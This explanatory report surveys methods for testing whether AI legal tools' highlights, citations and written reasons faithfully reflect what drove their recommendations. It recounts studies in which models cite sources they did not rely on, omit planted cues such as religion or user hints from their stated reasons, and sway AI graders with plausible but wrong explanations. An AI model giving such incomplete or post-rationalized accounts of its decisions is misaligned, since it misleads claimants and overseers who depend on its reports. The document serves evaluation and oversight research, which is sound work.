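MaRC's results are not contradictory, because faithfulness and legal merit are different things. In the earlier formula for Tarnwick's complaint, the model outputs 0.90 for the full text and 0.30 for blank text. The table compares the law firm's name with the three phrases a panellist might cite.

| Highlight | Probability on highlights alone | Probability with highlights removed | Both normalised scores |
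|---|---|---|---|
| Law firm's name | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| "contains the mark", "offered to sell" and "$9,000" | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.42 |

The firm's name scores higher than the legally relevant phrases on both tests, but no panel could use it as a reason. Its high score indicates a fault in the model, because the recommendation depends more on who wrote the complaint than on all those phrases together. A developer who discarded the highlight as implausible would lose the best evidence of that fault.

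Namazov and colleagues conclude that their model's reasons for predicting violations differ substantially from those of legal experts. This is probably right, but a highlighting method can also produce fragments by cutting text badly. In *Bul'ková v. Slovakia*, a woman sued in 1999 to make a man sell her a flat, and the court repeatedly adjourned hearings because he did not attend. MaRC's highlights include the adjournments and several dates from other steps in the proceedings. Dates matter in a complaint about slow proceedings, so the model may have used relevant information. But a lawyer can't use a date without knowing what happened on it, whether or not the model used that date for a relevant reason.

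To test whether MaRC cuts the text badly or the model reasons badly, researchers could give the model the first expert's passages and compute the same scores. If the model still predicted a violation with confidence, it could at least use proper legal grounds when it had them. If its confidence fell to the level for blank text, the fault would more likely lie with the model than with MaRC. The expert's passages would also have to do better than random passages of the same length and shape, because whole paragraphs give the model more natural text than fragments do.

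A highlight can also contain a signal that no reader would notice. Using film reviews, Jacovi and Goldberg trained a classifier only on the length of the highlighted text and its counts of punctuation marks and capital letters. It predicted one system's verdict 58% of the time, compared with 51% when it had the same measurements for the full review. The part of the system that gave the verdict had received only the highlighted words, so those words were sufficient by design. Their sufficiency doesn't establish that their meaning produced the verdict, as a reader would naturally assume.

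### Damaged text

The usual objection to deletion tests is that they run the model on text unlike anything it was trained on, such as court judgments with half the words missing or 95% of the page replaced by filler. If the model's confidence falls, the deleted words may have mattered, or the model may handle damaged text badly.

The human-rights results suggest that this problem arises in practice. Removing random text eliminated 45% of the difference between the model's confidence on the full text and on blank text. The evidence for each outcome may have been spread throughout the file, so that any deletion removed some of it, or the gaps in the text may have disrupted the model's predictions. The score would be the same either way, and a comparison with random text corrects for the disruption only if random gaps are as damaging as those left by removing the highlights.

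A tester can avoid the problem by replacing words instead of deleting them. Substituting another law firm's name leaves Tarnwick's complaint an ordinary document, so the fall in probability from 0.90 to 0.55 is hard to attribute to damaged text. This works for names, dates and nationalities, but less well for an offer to sell, because a natural replacement such as "the holder refused to sell" adds a new fact in the holder's favour. The test then compares an offer with a refusal instead of measuring the effect of omitting the offer.

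Another repair is to remove the highlighted text from the training cases as well, train a new model on what remains, and measure how much worse it predicts. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) mentions one such procedure, ROAR, but leaves it out of its analysis because it changes the model itself. The new model is trained on text with gaps, so gaps should no longer cause errors. But once the offer is removed, the new model may learn to rely on the price, even if the original model did not use it. Retraining therefore shows whether the removed text held information that nothing else supplied, not whether the original model used that text. A court that rents a commercial model and cannot retrain it also cannot use this test.

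Deletion tests work poorly when pieces of evidence overlap, even if the remaining text reads naturally. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that such tests assume that different parts of the input contribute independently. The offer and the price in Tarnwick's complaint overlap, so a highlight on the offer alone has low comprehensiveness.

### Length and training for the test

Longer highlights usually get better scores. The panellist learns nothing from a complaint that is highlighted in full, but it gets a perfect 1.00 on both tests because the highlights alone are the full text and removing them leaves a blank page. A fair comparison must therefore hold length constant or report scores at several lengths. According to Shanklin and colleagues, a widely used benchmark averages scores over highlights covering the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words.

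Length does not seem to explain why MaRC beat ISR. MaRC's highlights were longer (about 18 word units on average, compared with 13), but ISR produced so many more that it marked about 10% more text in total. The comparison with random text is less secure because the random baseline seems to have used ISR's rules for choosing passages, so its passages may have differed from MaRC's highlights in length and shape.

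A more serious concern is that MaRC's search aims at nearly the same quantities that the tests measure. ISR has a similar problem. It looks for the largest change when text is removed, which is close to comprehensiveness, the only one of the two tests on which it clearly beat chance. Good scores on these tests are therefore a poor guide to whether the text that either method highlights is faithful.

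MaRC's scores can still be accurate. If a short selection preserves the model's output and removing it weakens that output, the search has found text that has this effect on the model. But the effect may occur only under the artificial conditions of the search. The search can select odd combinations of fragments that produce a confident prediction when surrounded by filler but had little influence when the model read the whole document.

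If MaRC used blank filler during its search, a tester could replace the removed passages with neutral sentences from other cases and see whether the scores stay about the same. Testing a model with a known fault would be even more informative. The tester could train a model on complaints in which one law firm always wins, swap the firm's name for others to confirm that the model relies on it, and then see whether MaRC highlights the name. This test checks the highlights against the model's behaviour rather than against passages marked by lawyers.

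Some tests change the text only slightly. Jacovi and Goldberg describe one that assumes a model reasons similarly about similar inputs if it gives them similar outputs. Changing the date on Tarnwick's complaint should not affect the 0.90, so the highlights should stay where they are. If they move to another paragraph, the highlighting method looks unreliable. Passing the test is weak evidence of faithfulness, because a method that always highlights the opening line would pass every time.

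Another test compares two models that make the same decisions. A method that explains them differently counts as unfaithful, on the assumption that the models reason in the same way. This assumption can be wrong when the models have been compared only on a limited set of files. The municipality's Tools A and B gave the same recommendations on all 1,000 real claims, but only Tool B used nationality, so different highlights for the two tools would have been correct.

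Jacovi and Goldberg observe that researchers mostly use faithfulness tests to show that a method is unfaithful, and that researchers who try to show this will nearly always succeed. An explanation is simpler than the model, so it must be wrong about some inputs. They suggest asking how faithful a method is, and for which models, tasks or kinds of input. A method might be reliable enough for short complaints about domain names but fail on 40-paragraph human-rights cases. A court could learn very little about how the method performs on either kind of case from a single test on film reviews.

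### When the tests disagree

Even with natural text and highlights of equal length, one highlight can score better on sufficiency and another on comprehensiveness. The table shows the results, using the same formula, for both highlights from the earlier comparison of methods on Tarnwick's complaint. The first highlight came from deleting one phrase at a time and the second from integrated gradients.

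| Highlight | Probability on highlights alone | Probability with highlights removed | Normalised sufficiency | Normalised comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm's name and "contains the mark" | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Firm's name and "offered to sell" | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.92 | 0.62 |

The second highlight is better on sufficiency, because the offer adds 0.20 when it appears with only the firm's name. The first is better on comprehensiveness, because the price still has most of the same effect when the offer is removed. More careful testing would produce the same disagreement, because it does not come from measurement error.

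Shanklin and colleagues prove that such reversals can happen among three criteria. The third, *infidelity*, applies to methods that score each word, and measures how badly those scores predict the change in output when a tester alters the text. Their proof uses an invented model with four features and three explanations. Any two of the criteria rank some pair of the explanations in opposite orders. Adding a feature never lowers this model's output, so the disagreement does not depend on strange model behaviour.

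They argue that the criteria disagree because "faithful" is an incomplete requirement. An explanation has to make an accurate claim about the model, but a highlight doesn't specify its claim. It could mean that the recommendation depended on the marked words, or that those words were enough to produce it. Someone has to choose a claim, decide which altered texts are relevant to it, and decide how to combine the results. In their view, there is therefore no single correct measure of faithfulness, and the right choice depends on the explanation's form, its purpose and the rules that govern it.

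Lenders in the United States have had to state their principal reasons for refusing credit since 1976. Under the official interpretation, these reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed selecting the reasons by comparing the applicant's risk score with that of an approved reference applicant. Their method divides the difference between the two scores among factors such as credit history, then names the factors with the largest shares.

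The result depends on the reference applicant. Shanklin and colleagues favour someone who only just qualified, since the notice is meant to show people where they fell short. The bank's researchers allow this choice, but their own example uses a more comfortably qualified profile.

How to treat factors that work together is harder to settle. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. The bank's method splits the 4 points equally, 2 to each factor, so a notice with two reasons names missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either of the combined factors would remove all 4 points. If the lender's record of credit use is wrong, the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it.

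Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone would fix this example but fail where a penalty applies if either of two factors is bad. If both are bad, changing one leaves the penalty in place, so neither appears to have any effect. The offer and the price in Tarnwick's complaint have almost this relationship. Shanklin and colleagues do not propose a replacement rule, but conclude that a lender who divides joint effects between factors needs to justify doing so.

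An agency that uses highlights can apply the same reasoning. The holder of tarnwick-outlet.com wants to know what he would have to rebut to change the outcome, so comprehensiveness is the more relevant test for him. A panellist who plans to read only the highlighted passages needs them to be sufficient, although a sufficient highlight may omit a second passage that supports the same recommendation. Someone checking for improper influence should compare the complaint with an otherwise identical one from another law firm. Blank text is a poor comparison here because it removes the facts of the case along with the firm's name.

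An agency should make these choices before it sees the scores. Otherwise a supplier with ten criteria to choose from can report the one on which its tool scores best. The agency should also ask how random text scores on the same criterion, since Namazov and colleagues found that a comprehensiveness of 0.45 was no better than the score of random text.

### Changing a model to make it fairer

Agencies that test explanations may also want to know whether the tool treats groups equally, and a single audit that answered both questions would be convenient. El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, examined whether a method meant to reduce bias also changes how faithful a model's explanations are. They trained LEGAL-BERT on 9,000 human-rights cases to predict which articles of the Convention were at issue,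 then trained it again with an added penalty.

The penalty draws on a social psychology theory that stereotypes mostly concern how warm and how competent a group seems. During training, it pushed apart the model's internal representations of opposites on these two scales. The researchers repeated the training five times with different random starting points, because a single run can give a lucky result. The penalty seemed to improve accuracy in one run, but the average F1 fell from 0.670 to 0.656, a change within the normal variation between runs.

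The penalty did not make the model fairer. The researchers used words in the text to identify groups of cases, then measured the gap between groups in how often the model predicted each article. The average gap fell from 0.119 to 0.117 for ethnicity and rose from 0.149 to 0.156 for gender. They had decided beforehand that only a reduction of at least 0.05 would matter in practice.

Sufficiency did change. In this study, it measures how much the probability changes when the model receives only the most important words, so lower is better. SHAP scored each word's importance by estimating its average effect across many combinations of words.

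| Share of words kept | Original model | Model trained with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.129 | 0.160 |
| 5% | 0.128 | 0.170 |
| 10% | 0.128 | 0.180 |

The scores worsened in all five runs at every length, and they also worsened with integrated gradients. Comprehensiveness hardly changed. When the researchers paired the same words at random, which removed the penalty's connection to stereotypes, sufficiency worsened by a similar amount. The change therefore came from this kind of penalty in general, not from the attempt to remove bias.

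Because this attempt to remove bias failed, the study doesn't show how successful removal would affect explanations. El Kacemi and colleagues cite an earlier study of the same court's cases, in which other attempts to reduce bias left a related measure of sufficiency almost unchanged. Their own result shows that a faithfulness score can change while fairness stays the same, so an auditor who treated the score as a sign of fairness would have wrongly reported that fairness had changed.

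It is less clear that the explanations became less faithful. Keeping ten times as many important words should bring a model's output closer to its output on the full text. This made almost no difference for the original model, and it made the match worse for the other. The researchers acknowledge that masking words creates unnatural text on which the model's probabilities may be unreliable. The penalty may have changed the model's output on mostly masked text, with little effect on its output for real cases. The researchers also did not normalise their scores against blank text, so it is hard to tell whether even the original model's highlights carried much information.

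## How can cited evidence and written reasons be tested for faithfulness?

Many tools that draft rulings give their reasons in prose and cite documents instead of highlighting text. A tester can study these explanations the same way as highlights, by changing the input and running the tool again, but must first decide what a citation is supposed to show.

### Support and reliance

A cited source may support a statement even if the model did not rely on that source to produce it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, give the example of a model that names Berlin as the capital of Germany and cites a document containing that fact. The model could produce the same output by taking the answer from the document, or by generating it from its training and then picking a document that agreed, which they call *post-rationalization*.

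Suppose the tool in the domain-name case retrieves earlier decisions and drafts a ruling in favour of transfer. The draft states that an offer to sell a name to the owner of the mark indicates bad faith, and it cites an earlier decision. A panellist who reads that decision will find that it supports the statement. But when a tester removes the decision from the tool's input, the probability of transfer stays at 0.90, so the decision had no effect on the recommendation. When the tester instead changes the name of Tarnwick's law firm, the probability falls to 0.55.

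A cited decision may shape the sentence that cites it without affecting the recommended outcome. A tester therefore has to specify whether the test measures the decision's influence on the sentence or on the outcome. Influence on the outcome matters more to an adjudicator deciding whether to adopt the recommendation.

A tool can also rely on a source that doesn't support its statement. For example, it might misread a decision that refused transfer and therefore raise the probability.

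### Removing the cited passages

The simplest test of reliance takes four runs per file:

1. Run the tool and record its recommendation and the passages it cites.
2. Run it again on the unchanged file, to see whether the recommendation changes by itself.
3. Delete the cited passages and run it again.
4. Restore them, delete uncited passages of the same total length, and run it again.

Suppose an agency does this with 200 closed cases. Deleting the cited passages changes 60 recommendations, and deleting uncited passages of the same length changes 50. Deleting the cited passages therefore changes only 10 more recommendations, a difference of five percentage points. A supplier might present the first result alone as proof that the tool relied on its citations in 30% of cases.

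Whether those 10 cases could be chance depends on how the results overlap. They might look like this:

| | Deleting uncited text changes the recommendation | Deleting uncited text does not change it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting cited text changes it | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Deleting cited text does not change it | 20 | 120 | 140 |
| Total | 50 | 150 | 200 |

Only the 50 cases in which the two deletions had different effects help to compare them. Deleting the cited text changed the recommendation in 30 of these, and deleting the uncited text changed it in the other 20. If the choice of text made no difference, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 20% of the time. The results are compatible with a true difference anywhere from about two percentage points in favour of the uncited text to 12 points in favour of the cited text. If the two deletions had different effects in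 the same share of files, the agency would need roughly 800 files for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of five points.

The same totals could also be strong evidence. If all 50 recommendations that changed without the uncited text had also changed without the cited text, the split would be 10 to 0, which would happen by chance about once in 500 trials. The agency therefore has to keep the result for each case, not just the totals.

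The 50 recommendations may have changed because the tool used some of the uncited passages, in which case its citations are incomplete. Gaps in the text may also have disrupted the model, or its output may simply vary between runs. The second run helps to separate these possibilities. If 40 recommendations change when nobody has edited the file, most of the 50 changes are probably noise.

Redundant evidence can hide reliance. Suppose 100 of the files state the cited fact twice, for instance because a doctor's letter and the parent's application both record two seizures a month. These are the results for the two halves of the caseload:

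| | Cited passages deleted | Uncited passages deleted |
|---|---|---|
| 100 files that state the fact once | 35 change | 25 change |
| 100 files that state the fact twice | 25 change | 25 change |

In the second group, the cited passages seem to matter no more than other text. The tester then deletes both copies of the fact, and 70 of the 100 recommendations change, compared with 32 after deleting the same amount of other text. The tool relied on the fact all along but could get it from either place. The original comparison of 60 with 50 is therefore weak evidence either way about whether the tool relied on its citations. A better test requires finding every passage that repeats the cited fact, including in different words.

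### Replacing the authority

A tester can replace a cited authority with one that supports a different answer, which leaves the file readable. In Tarnwick's case, the replacement could be an invented decision in which a panel held that an offer to sell does not by itself show bad faith. If the tool relied on the original, the probability of transfer should fall, or the draft should explain why the new decision doesn't apply. If the draft cites the new decision for the old proposition, the tool has not used the new decision's content.

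*Cited but Not Consulted* (Sadhu, Arora and Seth, 2026) reports a related test on seven models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial ones. When instructed to name the authority they relied on, the models named the right one in 67% to 100% of their answers. The researchers then kept the facts the same and changed the authority or legal question, using about 30 cases for each comparison.

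| Task | What they changed | Share of answers that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Human-rights cases | The article of the Convention; US Supreme Court cases had a similar swap of subject area | 30% to 77% |
| Non-disclosure agreements | The obligation the model was asked about | 43% to 50% |
| Choosing what a US precedent decided | The precedent's name, which became "Doe v. Roe" | 0% to 22% |

Some of these changes reflect sensitivity to wording. For one pair of articles, rephrasing the question without changing its meaning altered 14% to 23% of verdicts, while changing the article altered 31% to 59%. The article therefore had a real effect, but the raw figures overstate it.

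An unchanged answer can also be correct, because a court might find no violation of either the right to private life or the ban on torture. On other facts, such as prison staff reading a detainee's letters, it might find a violation of the first but not the second. Sadhu and colleagues therefore also looked at cases in which the two correct answers differ. For the non-disclosure agreements, there were 12 such cases per model, and the models changed their answers in only 50% to 67% of them.

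Those figures could result from poor legal skill rather than unfaithfulness. On the wider sample, the models answered correctly 58% to 77% of the time. Suppose a model considered each obligation separately, with that accuracy and independent errors. It would give different answers when it got both right or both wrong, which would happen in about 51% to 64% of pairs. The observed range is almost the same, so the test can't distinguish a model that ignored the obligation from one that considered it and made mistakes.

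The low figures for precedents are also ambiguous. The researchers changed only the case's name, and they acknowledge that the name may have been redundant rather than ignored, because the surrounding text may already have contained everything the model needed.

A tester can change a decisive fact instead of an authority. For *JPO* (2026), a study of criminal judgments, lawyers edited one fact in each of 500 cases, such as the severity of an injury or the quantity of drugs, so that the outcome should change. The researchers then measured how often the model's prediction changed to match. They were worried that the model might learn to justify outcomes instead of reasoning towards them. In early experiments, the larger model that wrote its training examples could see the correct judgment and worked backwards from it.

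### Moving a citation with four words

Adding text to a document can show whether a model chooses citations by their meaning or merely by matching words. Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a model designed to answer from retrieved documents. They took a few words from the model's answer, appended them to a document it had not cited, and asked the question again. In up to 57% of cases, the model then cited the altered document.

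In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test on a much smaller model and compared the results with runs in which they planted nothing. In one example, the model named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. The researchers then copied four words of this answer into a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the summary, although the article about Ledger was still available.

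Citations moved in this way for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of statements on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. Three search tools made by training the same model with rewards for correct answers did no better, and one did slightly worse. Training a tool to give correct answers therefore doesn't seem to make its citations more faithful.

Another version of their test shows why the agency with 200 cases needed a comparison. The researchers planted words in a passage that the model had already cited for a different statement, then checked whether the new answer cited that passage anywhere. It did 79% to 90% of the time, down from 100% before the words were planted. Without that baseline, the high rate would look like widespread post-rationalization.

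Even the lower figures may not show unfaithful citation. Once the words are in the plot summary, a model told to answer from the documents may cite the summary because the answer appears there. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this but did not check by hand how often it happens. For a court, though, a citation that moves this easily shows where the words of an answer appear but gives little evidence of why the tool recommended the outcome.

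### Planting a cue

Written reasons can also leave out something that influenced the recommendation. To test for this, researchers plant a cue that should not matter, such as a name, a nationality or a hint at the answer. They run the tool with and without the cue, find the files in which the recommendation changes, and check whether the reasons admit the cue's effect:

admission rate = changed files in which the reasons cite the cue / all changed files

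*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. One test varied a single sentence about religion in 2,500 loan applications. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where its decision changed. For one applicant, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other. The municipality's Tool B similarly gives the same seizures different weight when a parent's nationality changes.

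A tester needs a large sample to detect an effect this small. Random changes in recommendations would go in each direction about equally often, so Arcuschin and colleagues tested whether one direction was more common. This is the same comparison as 30 with 20 in the agency's trial. In hiring, the effects missing from the models' written reasons were mostly between three and five points, in favour of women and of applicants with names associated with Black people. For many other combinations of model and attribute, the written reasons did include the attribute.

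Reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer, also fail to mention some of what influenced their answers. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 12 of these models 498 multiple-choice questions and planted hints, such as a user's suggested answer. When a hint changed the answer, the rate at which models acknowledged it ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. In earlier work that Young cites, the rate was 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

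Using a keyword count, Young found acknowledgements of the influence in the models' working about 87.5% of the time, but in their final answers only 28.6% of the time. A tool that shows an adjudicator only the finished draft could therefore leave out an acknowledgement that was in the working. The exact rates are uncertain because different automatic methods of judging the same answers gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

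A high admission rate does not show that explanations are faithful either, because an explanation that repeats the whole file will mention every cue, and so will a standard paragraph stating that the municipality considered the parent's age, income and nationality. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, therefore measured whether explanations mention influential words more often than words with little influence. They inserted random adjectives and adverbs into questions and correlated each word's effect on the model's probabilities with whether the explanation mentioned it.

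For the largest model tested, explanations of common-sense answers left out only 24% of the words that had changed an answer. But those explanations repeated much of the question, so the correlation between a word's influence on the answer and its appearance in the explanation was just 0.08. On a task that compared two sentences, explanations left out more of the influential words (29%), but the correlation was 0.41, so a reader would learn more from them about which words had mattered.

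### Is silence the same as unfaithfulness?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that planted-cue tests treat incomplete reasons as false. A model's computation involves far more than a few paragraphs can describe, so any written account must leave things out. In their test, at least 80% of the answers that followed a hint came with reasoning that didn't mention it. They then had each model answer the same question many times to see whether its reasoning would eventually mention the hint.

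When the hint was a professor's opinion, one model mentioned it at least once in 16 attempts in nearly 90% of cases, while two other models did so in fewer than 50%. When the hint was hidden in formatting or metadata, more attempts hardly increased the chance that a model would mention it.

This suggests that some omissions are a matter of selection, but that is little help to a claimant, who receives only one letter. If each attempt had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 attempts would mention it 89% of the time, but any single letter would still have an 87% chance of omitting it.

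Their more important finding is that a hint can act through the written reasoning without being mentioned in it. In Tool B, a parent's nationality might lead the model to describe the seizures as mild and then, because of that description, to recommend refusal. The letter would accurately report the last step but omit the influence of nationality. A developer might call this reasoning partly faithful, but the parent would still lack the fact needed for an appeal.

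### Predicting nearby cases

A faithful explanation should help a reader predict what the model will do when the facts change slightly. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turned this idea into a test with 18 models and 7,000 pairs of similar cases, on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. The test works like this:

1. A model answers a question about one case and explains its answer.
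2. An observer, which is another AI model, sees the question and the answer, and predicts the first model's answer in a case that differs in one or two features.
3. The observer predicts again after reading the explanation.
4. The first model answers the second case, and the researchers count the correct predictions.

The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations achieve:

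normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If observers are right 80% of the time without explanations and 86% with them, the gain is 0.06 / 0.20, or 30% of the possible improvement. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%, so their explanations carried useful information about their behaviour. Models that give inconsistent answers can't score 100%. For one of them, an observer who always predicted its most common answer would have reached only 78%.

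The researchers also gave observers explanations written by a different model that had reached the same answer, and these worked almost as well. For the Claude models, the gain was 28.0% with another model's explanation and 30.2% with their own. Across five families of models, a model's own explanation added 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points over another model's. Mayne and colleagues see this difference as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. Its small size also means that most of the benefit came from a sensible account of the case, which an outsider could write.

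Between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women. Its explanation cited a preference for not intervening when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved into the men. Misleading explanations were not mostly about protected characteristics. When models predicted people's incomes, changes to education or occupation made misleading explanations more likely, but changes to race, sex or age did not.

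The two sets of findings are compatible because the tests cover different changes. Suppose the municipality tests Tool B on 200 altered files, changing facts such as the number of seizures in 190 of them and only the parent's nationality in the other 10.

| | Correct predictions without letters | Correct predictions with letters |
|---|---|---|
| 190 files with different medical or family facts | 150 | 180 |
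| 10 files with a different nationality | 2 | 2 |
| All 200 files | 152 (76%) | 182 (91%) |

The normalised gain is 0.15 / 0.24, or about 63%, far above what any of the 18 models achieved. Readers can learn a lot from the letters about how the tool treats seizures, but cannot use them to discover that it discriminates. Mayne and colleagues warn that their measure describes the average case and may not be enough where safety depends on the worst case. An agency should therefore report predictions about nationality and other forbidden factors separately.

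Planted-cue tests may also become less useful as models improve, because Mayne and colleagues expect better models to resist irrelevant hints. If a hint changes no recommendations, there is no influence to disclose in the written reasons. Such resistance is desirable, but it would reveal little about how faithfully the tool explains its use of relevant evidence.

### Does the test only check for a consistent story?

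Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) argue in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* that many supposed tests of faithfulness examine only a model's outputs. In their view, such tests can show that the outputs are consistent with each other, but not that the model's explanations match its internal workings.

Siegel and colleagues reply that changing the input does reveal something about the model. If the recommendation changes when only the nationality does, then it depended on nationality in that file, and an explanation can be right or wrong about this. They add that methods for looking inside a model are not guaranteed to work. One method, meant to detect the knowledge stored in a model from its internal signals, often picked up unrelated features instead.

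The objection holds for weaker tests. If a tester only checks whether a letter agrees with its recommendation, Tool B will pass every time, because it always gives reasons that support its recommendation. *RFEval* (2026) therefore requires more than consistency. It inserts an argument for a different conclusion into the model's reasoning and checks whether the subsequent reasoning or the answer changes. For example, a tester could insert a paragraph explaining why frequent seizures make an illness serious. If the tool still recommended refusal and did not address the argument, its written reasoning probably had little effect on the outcome.

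Some unfaithful accounts would pass all these tests. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that added 36 and 59. When researchers asked how, its explanation was the method taught in schools: adding the digits and carrying the one. An analysis of its internal signals showed that it had partly used memorised patterns for numbers of about that size. Both methods give 95, so the researchers could not have detected the difference from the answer. A legal tool might likewise reach an outcome by recognising a familiar type of file while its draft describes a step-by-step application of the statute.

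A failed test is therefore more informative than a passed one. If the recommendation repeatedly changes when the tester changes the nationality, and the reasons never mention nationality, then the reasons omit a factor that affected the recommendation. If the recommendation stays the same, the tester has ruled out only the influence of nationality, and only in the files tested.

### Why another model's approval is not a test

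An agency could inexpensively have a second AI model read every draft and approve the explanations that look faithful. But a model that sees only the file, the recommendation and the reasons doesn't have enough information to judge faithfulness. Like any other reader of the real files, it could not tell the municipality's Tools A and B apart.

Plausible writing can also mislead graders. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, asked 14 AI graders whether answers to questions about images were correct. The graders saw the same answers with and without explanations.

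| | No explanation | Plain justification | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 42.4% | 29.7% | 28.6% |
| Correct answers rejected | 23.3% | 12.6% | 11.7% |

Explanations made the graders more willing to accept any answer, right or wrong. Their overall accuracy fell by less than two points, so an agency that monitored only accuracy would barely notice that they were catching far fewer errors. When graders had called an answer "definitely incorrect", a plausible explanation led them to accept it 36% to 39% of the time. Two of the 14 graders were exceptions and rejected more wrong answers when they saw an explanation. The questions were about charts, medical images and photographs, not law, but explanations may sway graders just as easily on a contested statute.

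Graders designed for legal text have a different limitation. Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, trained models to prefer legal answers that the retrieved documents support. They call this faithfulness, but support doesn't show that the tool relied on those documents. Before this training, most of the models scored only slightly above chance on a general test of such judgements and tended to favour shorter answers. Training improved accuracy on legal questions by up to 25.6 points. Such a grader could help a judge find unsupported statements in a draft, but even a perfect one would approve Tarnwick's citation to a sound decision that the tool had ignored.

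AI graders can still help with a real test. After a tester has changed the nationality and found which recommendations changed, a model can read the letters and record which ones cite nationality as a reason. People should check a sample of these records, since Zaman and Srivastava found that their grader agreed with their judgements only 80% of the time, and models also disagreed when Namazov and colleagues asked them to assess highlights.

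### What a court or agency needs

Like deletion tests on highlights, most of these tests require only the tool's inputs and outputs, though inserting an argument into the model's reasoning also requires access to that reasoning. But the court needs permission to run the tool many times. The four-run test on 200 files takes 800 runs, or 4,000 if each run is done five times.

The court also needs the exact version of the model that made the recommendation. If the supplier has updated it, a changed outcome could come from the update instead of the deleted passage. A contract could require the supplier to keep old versions available until the time for appeals has passed. Keeping them is especially important for a product such as Learned Hand, which combines models from three companies, because a change to any of them could affect a draft.

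Finally, someone has to store everything the model received, including the case file, the instructions, the retrieved passages and their order, and settings such as how much randomness the model uses. Khan and Bhuyan used the same text, the same instructions and no randomness, so they could treat an unedited run as an exact repeat of the original. If a tool's output varies, the tester has to run each version of a file several times and compare how often each outcome occurs.

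To test whether a tool relied on a retrieved decision, the tester should first delete that decision while holding the other retrieved passages fixed. If the tool is allowed to search again, it may find another decision that makes the same point and give the same recommendation, even if it had relied on the deleted one. The tester should then repeat the deletion with a new search allowed, to see how the whole system behaves.

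A claimant who has only the decision letter can't run these tests. A court could appoint an expert to run them, as the Vienna court appointed one in CK's case, but the expert could do so only if the agency had kept the inputs and the supplier still had the model.
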